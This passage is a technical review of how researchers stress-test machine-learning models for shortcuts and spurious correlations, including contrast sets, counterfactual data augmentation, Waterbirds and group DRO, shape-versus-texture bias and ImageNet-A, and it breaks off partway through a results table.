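In a project by Gardner and colleagues, researchers edited test items from ten datasets, often ones they had built themselves. They listed the abilities each dataset was meant to test, drew items from its test set, and edited each item to target one of those abilities, usually so that the right answer changed. For most datasets this took one to three minutes per item, or about a week's work for 1,000 items, but sentence parsing took 15 minutes per item.

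A test item and its edited versions form a contrast set. One example comes from NLVR2, where a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence correctly says that one photograph shows two chow dogs of similar colour and pose face to face. Three edits change the sentence, one by replacing the dogs with cats, one by changing two to three, and one by making the colours different. A fourth edit keeps the sentence and replaces the photograph. Each edit makes the sentence false.

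Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. A model that answers "true" to everything gets no credit for the chow dogs set. Longer sets are harder to pass by luck. Someone tossing a coin would pass 25% of sets with two items but only 3% of sets with five, so comparing consistency between datasets whose sets differ in length is risky.

These are the results for six of the ten datasets. The DROP scores for original and edited items give partial credit for partly correct answers.

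| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim or oppose it? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| IMDb | Is a film review favourable? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
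| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Each IMDb set contains one original and one edit. The model got 6.2% of originals and 15.8% of edits wrong, which adds up to 22.0%, and 22.2% of the sets contained a mistake. Because these totals nearly match, hardly any set can have contained two mistakes, so in nearly every failed set the model gave both versions the same label.

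The most striking result is in parsing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser got both sentences in such a pair right 17.3% of the time, while guessing at random between the two choices would get both right 25% of the time. It seems to have chosen based on the words before the phrase, regardless of what the phrase contained. A parser of the same kind scores 95.7% on a standard test. Gardner and colleagues doubt that ordinary testing would ever have found the problem, because any particular combination, such as "demanded talks with", is rare.

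Models might score lower on edited items because the items are harder or more confusing. To check, the researchers tested themselves on items from four datasets, using items their colleagues had edited. On film reviews they scored 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, so added difficulty can't explain the model's ten-point drop. On Quoref, which asks which person or thing a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of the model's 15-point drop may be due to harder or more confusing items.

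As with other stress tests, a high score doesn't prove that a model is reliable, because a set contains only a few of the possible changes. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat consistency as an upper limit on how well a model handles inputs close to the tested ones.

### When ignoring a cue helps on new data

Most of the edits described so far change the right answer. Veitch and colleagues developed a theory for features that should not affect a model's answer, such as a film's genre. A counterfactually invariant model gives the same answer to X(z) for every z. If z is genre, X(z) is the review that the same person with the same opinion would have written about a film of genre z. Nobody can check this condition directly, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues instead worked out what pattern an invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends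 on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

If the label is a star rating, the label causes the text, because the writer's opinion shapes the review. An invariant model's predictions then can't depend on genre among reviews with the same rating. If the label is the number of "helpful" votes, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose the unwanted cue is now whether the review is positive, and it is correlated with helpfulness only because of a common cause. For example, book reviewers might be more cheerful, and book buyers might also vote more generously. In this case, an invariant model's predictions can't depend at all on whether the review is positive.

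The difference matters when classifying film reviews, for example. Suppose that 30% of horror reviews and 70% of romance reviews are favourable, and that a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly in every combination of genre and verdict. It will label 34% of horror reviews favourable (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%) and 66% of romance reviews. This gap exists because reviewers favoured more of the romance films. Forcing the two shares to be equal would make the model misclassify reviews it had classified correctly. Among favourable reviews, it classifies 90% correctly in both genres, as the theory requires. It is still 90% accurate on another website where 70% of horror reviews and 30% of romance reviews are favourable. The accuracy of a model that used only genre would fall from 70% to 30%.

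The guarantee mentioned earlier, that the invariant model with the lowest error on the old data is also the best invariant model on the new data, rests on these conditions:

1. The causes work the same way in both places. Only the common causes, or the way examples came to be selected, may differ.
2. Each label is as common in the new data as in the old.
3. If the text causes the label, the association with the cue must be purely spurious. That is, once we know the cue, the parts of the text that it doesn't influence tell us everything the text can about the label.
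4. Also if the text causes the label, the association must come from either a common cause or selection, but not both. A common cause must simply add its effect to that of the text.

If the label causes the text, the first two conditions are enough.

A model that isn't invariant might still do better than the best invariant one. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful in every setting. An invariant model has to ignore that detail because enthusiasm influenced it, so it loses useful information.

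Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews by penalising BERT during training whenever its predictions departed from the required pattern. In one experiment, BERT predicted whether a review was helpful. They set up the training data so that positive reviews were mostly unhelpful, then reversed this in the test data. Without the penalty, BERT did worse than guessing when the test data differed most from the training data. With the right penalty, it was slightly less accurate on data like its training data but stayed much more accurate as the association changed.

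Using the wrong penalty could be harmful. In another experiment, BERT predicted whether a product was clothing, a case where the label causes the text. The researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, which shouldn't affect the category. The penalty designed for the opposite causal direction made BERT more sensitive to these swaps. A developer who wants a model to ignore a cue therefore needs to know something about how the data arose.

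### Which associations should a model ignore?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding every association between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which is more common in favourable film reviews. A competent reader knows that it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, so doesn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the association is useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately, but their claim concerns tests of whether a machine understands language.

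Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such associations differ in whether changing the word changes the label. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both more common in favourable reviews. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the opinion as it was, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Some groups of reviewers may dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group for whom "amazing" is an insult. A word can also affect the label without being associated with it. If "isn't" were equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, it would predict nothing, yet adding it to a sentence can reverse the meaning. Somebody who knows the task therefore has to decide which associations are dangerous, because word counts can't show this.

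*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) takes a similar view of invariance, arguing that most features researchers call spurious affect the label in some inputs, so a model shouldn't ignore them.

Ravuru and Srivastava, whose automatic edits are described in the last section, provide some evidence on words like "amazing". They looked for words strongly associated with the verdict in two sets of film reviews, then had a language model rewrite reviews to remove each word but keep the opinion. BERT's confidence in the associated verdict fell by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the 13 words or patterns they could test met their standard for a shortcut. They trained BERT only once on each dataset, but the result supports Eisenstein's distinction. BERT apparently inferred the opinion from the rest of the review when one such word was missing.

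### Does training on edited text help?

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggested that training on edited text makes models more reliable, but later results on natural language inference were mostly negative. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited data gave no advantage on MNLI, whose texts come from a wider range of sources.

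In the original experiments, BERT scored 64.6% on the stress-test pairs with revised premises after training on the mixed set, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. A 20-point gain on edited text may therefore come with no gain on new natural text, although the two experiments used different models.

This is partly because edits repeat most of the original. The mixed set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, while the ordinary set contained 60,200. Huang and colleagues point out that writing a new example takes workers about as long as editing an old one, so new examples give a developer more varied data for the same money.

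Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that these edits have a more basic problem. They teach the model to ignore whatever the editor left unchanged, whether or not it matters. Take the premise that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor turns the true hypothesis that the two children are eating something into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" does in the film reviews, so the model learns to ignore it. But "two" matters, because changing it to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

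To test this, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. When all the edits inserted words or phrases, the model trained on edits did better on other insertions (79.3% against 74.9%) but much worse on edits that added or removed a negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Mixing several kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI. As the training set grew, however, the advantage of edited pairs disappeared at around 2,000 examples, probably because workers kept making the same few kinds of change.

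Edits can also strengthen the cues they are supposed to remove, such as negation. After editing, an even larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, training on edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

As a remedy, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues recommend edits that change the label about half the time. If 70% of the texts containing some word have one label and every edit changes the label, the share becomes 30% in the edited texts. If only half the edits change the label, the share becomes 50% and the word no longer predicts it. Their analysis of existing contrast sets fits this calculation. The BoolQ edits changed the answer somewhat less than half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer. The IMDb edits always changed the label, and single words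 predicted it about as well as before. The calculation assumes that an editor's choice of words to change is unrelated to whether the label changes, which the researchers admit is unrealistic for human editors.

Training on the film reviews may still have worked because the editors found the parts of a review that mean the same thing on another website. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) took the training reviews and replaced the passages people had marked as carrying the opinion with random words. An SVM's accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. When they replaced the other passages instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp, so those passages apparently helped mostly on IMDb itself.

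These results suggest that edits help in training when they cover most of the ways the answer could change. A worker reversing a film review has to change opinions throughout, but one editing a one-line hypothesis can stop after a single word, so the model learns nothing about the other words that could have changed the answer. Nobody in this dispute objects to using edits as tests, and Huang and colleagues explicitly recommend it.

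### Edits written by language models

Early programs for reversing a text's meaning were crude. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) cites a review that said a film "tried to show how racism was bad", which an earlier method changed to "racism was best". Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compared human edits with automatic ones from that period as training data for BERT. The human edits gave accuracy 5 to 22 points higher on Amazon reviews and 2 to 10 points higher on Yelp.

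Later programs did better when they added only a small number of edits. *CREST* (2023) added machine-written edits equal to 4% of the IMDb training data and kept only those whose label had changed as intended. These edits improved accuracy on reviews from other sources more than human edits did. When the researchers added edits equal to 85% of the data, accuracy on those other sources began to fall.

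Current language models write fluent edits. For *LIBERTy* (2026), 13 people rated generated texts an average of 4.79 out of 5 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency. But a fluent edit can still have the wrong label. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model feedback on its edits and lets it try again. This addresses a common fault of simpler methods, which often change a person or thing in one place but not elsewhere in the text.

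Checking labels by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a second language model as a judge. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people on edits meant to change the label. The judges overestimated how many edits had succeeded on some tasks and underestimated it on others. For sentiment edits by one small Qwen model, people thought 62% had changed the label, while the figure from Phi-4, a model from another company, was 86%. For the same Qwen model's edits to inference pairs, the figures were 100% from people and 65% from Phi-4.

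The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and had not been specially trained on the dataset. Judges trained on the dataset were usually the best at the task, but their judgments of edits matched people's less closely. They may have learned the shortcuts that the edits are meant to expose. Even the best judges' results differed from people's by an average of 23 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the labels. The human standard is also uncertain, because the participants agreed with one another only moderately.

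Ravuru and Srivastava's system follows the advice about independence by using GPT-4o to write the edits and a Qwen model to check them. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the right label. Those edits were meant to preserve the label in short texts, and results are worse on harder material. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a language model to insert reasoning errors into scientific papers and tested whether automatic reviewers noticed them. Human annotators judged 88% of the changes to the papers' logic to be correct. They disagreed most often about edited conclusions, partly because adding a word like "significant" does not always make a claim unsound.

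Wrong labels matter most when a tester reports consistency. If 6% of edits have the wrong label, a perfect model will score 94% on individual edits. With four edits per contrast set, it will be marked correct on every edit in only about 78% of sets (0.94⁴), and a tester who didn't know about the wrong labels would blame the model for the other 22%.

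## Composite images: wrong backgrounds and wrong textures

A tester can cut the object out of a photograph and paste it onto a different background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Researchers still use it as a standard test for spurious correlations in images.

### Birds on the wrong background

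Sagawa and colleagues started with CUB, a collection of bird photographs with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out every bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. A model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, so a model can classify 95% of them correctly from the background alone.

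Bird and background together define four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, unlike the training set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water. Otherwise there would be too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. To report average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's result by its share of the training set, so the average estimates accuracy on new data with the same mixture as the training set.

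After ordinary training, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, where guessing would give 50%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training mixture, its errors lowered the average by only half a percentage point. The gap was larger for hair colour in the CelebA face photographs, where the network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

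### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. Sagawa and colleagues studied an alternative called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and each L is the average loss on one group. The training program gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that group counts more in later steps. Training requires a group label for every picture, but the finished model works without these labels.

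With default settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. The network was large enough to fit the training data perfectly. After ordinary training, it classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, so the loss on those images was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing to reduce. The network had apparently memorised them without learning anything that helped with new images.

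Group DRO did much better when the researchers prevented such a perfect fit. They tried making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than the default, and they tried stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on Waterbirds.

| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
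| Strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the same restrictions made accuracy on the worst group much lower. A network that can't fit every picture has to get some wrong, and errors on the rarest group affect the average least.

Small groups are also the easiest to memorise, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

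In a final comparison with more tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower (93.5% against 97.0%). Ordinary training is therefore the better choice if the groups appear in the same proportions in use as in training. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both models and the other three groups keep their relative sizes, the weighting formula from the first section can be used to find the break-even point. Group DRO would have the higher average accuracy once waterbirds on land made up more than about 12% of the pictures in use.

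The group labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the real cue, gender, with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared to 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

But a developer would probably find tuning harder than the researchers did. The researchers chose their settings using balanced backgrounds in the validation set (examples for comparing versions of a model before the final test). A validation set of the same size with the same mix of backgrounds as the training data would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to compare settings reliably.

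Group DRO also needs some mismatched pictures in the training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that methods that retrain only a network's last layer need them too. It used a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background. Its own method first trains a vision-language model to ignore backgrounds in general, then trains it on the birds. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even on this version, so a good result on Waterbirds no longer does much to distinguish a method.

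### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

A developer who picks the shortcut-removal method that does best on Waterbirds may get one that does poorly on other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies across datasets. Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do somewhat better on CelebA, but worse on NICO++, a collection of real photographs of objects in varied surroundings. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores were about equally spread out on these two datasets, so the reversal didn't happen because all the methods had reached the ceiling on one of them.

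Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They call this ERM failure, after empirical risk minimisation, the technical name for ordinary training.
2. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies (discriminative power).
3. The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones (convergent validity).

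To apply the third criterion, they needed a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the cue. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

K = log(probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model)

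A high K means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. To check this, the researchers altered Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between birds and backgrounds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. NICO++ is difficult, as even the best method scored only 37.8% on its worst group, but a spurious correlation doesn't seem to be the main reason. A method designed to remove one can do little there, which would help explain why the rankings differ. By the third criterion, benchmarks this different should disagree, so the disagreement doesn't count against either.

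ImageNetBG, a test of whether classifiers depend on backgrounds, failed all three criteria. Models trained in the ordinary way did almost equally well on all its groups. The MNLI sentence pairs, grouped by whether they contain negation, failed the third criterion. Waterbirds tied for the highest score on the third with Citybirds, a copy that the researchers made by pasting the birds onto urban and rural scenes instead. A benchmark and its near-copy will naturally give similar results, so this is weaker support for Waterbirds than it seems.

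Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In a trial on eight datasets, this rule did at least as well as two alternatives on five. Compared with choosing the method with the best overall record, it gained only about 0.3 percentage points on average, while choosing the method with the best record on valid benchmarks gained about 0.8. The trial therefore supports discarding invalid benchmarks more than looking for the one with the closest K.

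Rankings can also change between studies that use the same benchmarks. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, replaced DFR as the best on Waterbirds. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), DFR had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds, NICO++ and MetaShift. That comparison used its own selection of pictures, which may explain why DFR did well on NICO++.

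### Planting a cue by choosing patients

A bird pasted into a forest can have rough edges or the wrong lighting. These flaws make the pictures less like real photographs, but they don't explain the gap between groups on Waterbirds, because the birds with matching backgrounds are pasted too. A photographer could instead place real objects against chosen backgrounds, as in ObjectNet. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) introduces a spurious correlation into a set of existing medical scans without altering the scans.

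They used magnetic resonance scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from one hospital. Each scan consists of about 250 flat images, or slices, and the model has to predict whether a slice contains a tumour. They first set aside 150 randomly chosen patients for testing. For training and validation, they took slices with tumours only from patients with one characteristic, and slices without tumours only from patients with another. In one version, all the tumour slices came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all the others from 3-tesla scanners.

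These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Planted cue | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (three training sets of different sizes) | 71–76% | 77–82% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical flip | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |

The validation slices contain the same planted correlation as the training slices, so they serve as a random held-out test. With field strength as the cue, the model scored almost perfectly on them but close to chance on the test patients. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and got similar results. They found this cue because the hospital's records include the scanner's field strength. They report that people can't tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye, so nobody would have found it by looking at the images. The vertical flip, by contrast, is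 a cue the researchers created by turning images upside down.

The main advantage over pasting is that only the choice of training data is artificial. The test slices are real images from randomly chosen patients, so 52% is probably close to how the model would do on similar patients at that hospital. The estimate is inexact, partly because the researchers left out slices near the edge of a tumour. In Waterbirds, by contrast, both the training and test pictures are composites.

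But choosing patients gives less control than pasting, which can put the same bird on both backgrounds and change nothing else. Patients scanned on different machines may differ in other ways. The training set for ethnicity is also smaller, with 4,974 slices compared with 6,490 in the smallest set without a planted cue, so less data may partly explain the lower test score for ethnicity.

The planted correlations are also perfect, whereas 5% of the training birds in Waterbirds have the wrong background. A model can therefore fit the training slices equally well by looking for tumours or for signs of a particular scanner. SpurBreast shows that a network can learn to use field strength, but not how much it would rely on it in a hospital where, say, 70% of the tumour slices came from one kind of scanner.

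### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

Composite images can also put two properties of the object itself in conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this with shape and surface texture to study how people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. A CNN, such as ResNet-50, is an image network that applies the same small filters across a whole picture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

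The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 pictures of textures. For an animal, the texture was usually its skin or fur, and for a bottle it was a picture crowded with bottles. They used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They combined the two sets by style transfer, a technique that adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the surface patterns of another. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

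The best-known example is a photograph of a cat redrawn with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71% confidence and the composite "Indian elephant" with 64%. Since neither answer is exactly wrong, the researchers counted how often each cue won:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A shape answer is the category of the outline, and a texture answer is the category of the surface. The formula excludes all other answers.

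Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. For the four networks in the study, it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another ten people, told to ignore the shape and go by the texture, still often chose the shape.

The preference for texture comes at least partly from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for one trained on the originals. Training on both sets and then again on the originals gave an accuracy of 76.7%.

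The researchers also argue that a stronger shape bias makes networks more accurate on damaged images, but their results are mixed. On a test with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, the ordinary network had an error score of 76.7. Training on both ordinary and redrawn pictures lowered it to 69.3. The network trained only on redrawn pictures had a shape bias of 81% but scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary one, so shape bias alone can't account for the improvement.

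### What a forced choice leaves out

Cats with elephant skin don't appear in real photographs, so shape bias doesn't directly measure accuracy in use. It matters only if it reflects how a network classifies ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree.

Images with conflicting cues can't distinguish a network that ignores shape from one that uses shape but gives texture more weight. Suppose a network adds up points for each category and needs three points to recognise a cat. In an ordinary photograph, the cat's shape contributes four points and its fur contributes five. When the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" gets five points and "cat" gets four, so the network classifies the image as an elephant and has a shape bias of 0%. Yet it would still recognise a cat from either cue alone. Another network gets five points from the fur and none from the shape. Its shape bias is also 0%, but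 it fails whenever the fur isn't visible. The two networks would therefore perform very differently on, for example, blurred photographs.

The formula also hides how often a network gives either a shape or a texture answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network giving 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one giving 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers testers allow. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could use all their usual labels, they gave on average 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers on these images. When testers considered only a preselected set of labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives shape biases of 16% and 40%.

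Many of the images are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. A person who can't make out the texture has little choice but to go by the shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how the experiment presented shape and texture. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of shape. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. A control experiment in the original study provides some evidence for the first objection.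 When Geirhos and colleagues filled the outline of an object with a texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is missing, rather than putting cues in conflict. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and changed them in four ways. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape, such as the outline of an ear, by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

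Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, and CLIP is the model that matches images with text.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
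| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy on images with little texture, but barely a quarter when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. But a better training procedure more than doubled the same network's score with local shape disrupted. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture.

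Shuffling disrupts shape, but it also creates hard edges between the pieces. As a control, the researchers drew these edges over unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy, while full shuffling reduced it to 6.9%. The edges therefore caused about half of the accuracy loss seen with full shuffling.

Most of the 800 photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and telling a dog from a car doesn't require much detail. When the researchers tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Texture mattered more than in the main experiment, but disrupting shape still reduced accuracy more.

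Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that these losses aren't comparable. If shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog than smoothing does, any classifier will lose more accuracy from shuffling, whichever cue it prefers. They therefore measured the damage separately from the networks under test. They described each picture by a fixed set of image measurements, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

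1 − J(changed pictures) / J(original pictures)

and is zero if the categories remain as distinct as before.

They compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which distorts shape without creating the hard edges that shuffling does. At equal levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. This suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

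The new result has a similar weakness, because blurring damages shape as well as texture. In Jiang and colleagues' check, the blurred pictures scored 0.57 on a measure of how well edges survive, where 1 means no change. The filter that Burgert and colleagues used scored 0.86 on the same measure, so it removed texture with less harm to shape. The measure of damage also depends on which image measurements the researchers chose, and a network may use information that those measurements miss. The experiments support the view that CNNs use both shape and texture, but they don't settle which one matters more.

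## Real photographs that models find hard: ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

One objection to test images such as a cat with elephant skin is that a classifier in use will never be shown one. Real, unedited photographs avoid this objection, but testers then need a way to find unusual ones. Two test sets from 2019 do this differently. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from the web that a particular kind of network misclassified. For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed household objects at assigned angles and in assigned rooms.

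### Keeping the photographs a network gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe how they made ImageNet-A. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, leaving out those that are easily confused. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier says little about a network, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a serious error. They then collected the photographs in four steps:

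1. They downloaded photographs that users had labelled or tagged with these categories, from sites such as iNaturalist (for wildlife) and Flickr.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded it if either network got any crop right, or gave the right category more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as Persian cat and lynx, so that a few common mistakes wouldn't fill the set.
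4. Graduate students, who had memorised the categories, picked out clear photographs that fitted only one of them.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in total.

Ordinary classifiers usually classify at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs in these categories correctly, but a new ResNet-50 trained from scratch classified only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. The researchers estimate that their students would get about 90% right, so most of the photographs are recognisable, at least to people who know the categories well.

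After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed several apparent shortcuts. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. Other mistakes had no obvious cause, such as labelling swimming alligators as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The filter keeps images that were misclassified for any reason, so a score on ImageNet-A doesn't show how often spurious correlations caused the errors.

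### What the filter does to a score

Adversarial filtering keeps only the test items that a chosen model gets wrong. Suppose two equally accurate networks each misclassify 20 of the same 100 photographs, including 10 that both get wrong. If a tester keeps only the first network's 20 mistakes, the first network scores 0% and the second scores 50%. If the tester keeps the second network's mistakes instead, the scores are reversed.

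Something similar happened with ImageNet-A. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested several networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. One of the networks was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network that doesn't use the small repeated filters of a CNN.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 14.2% |
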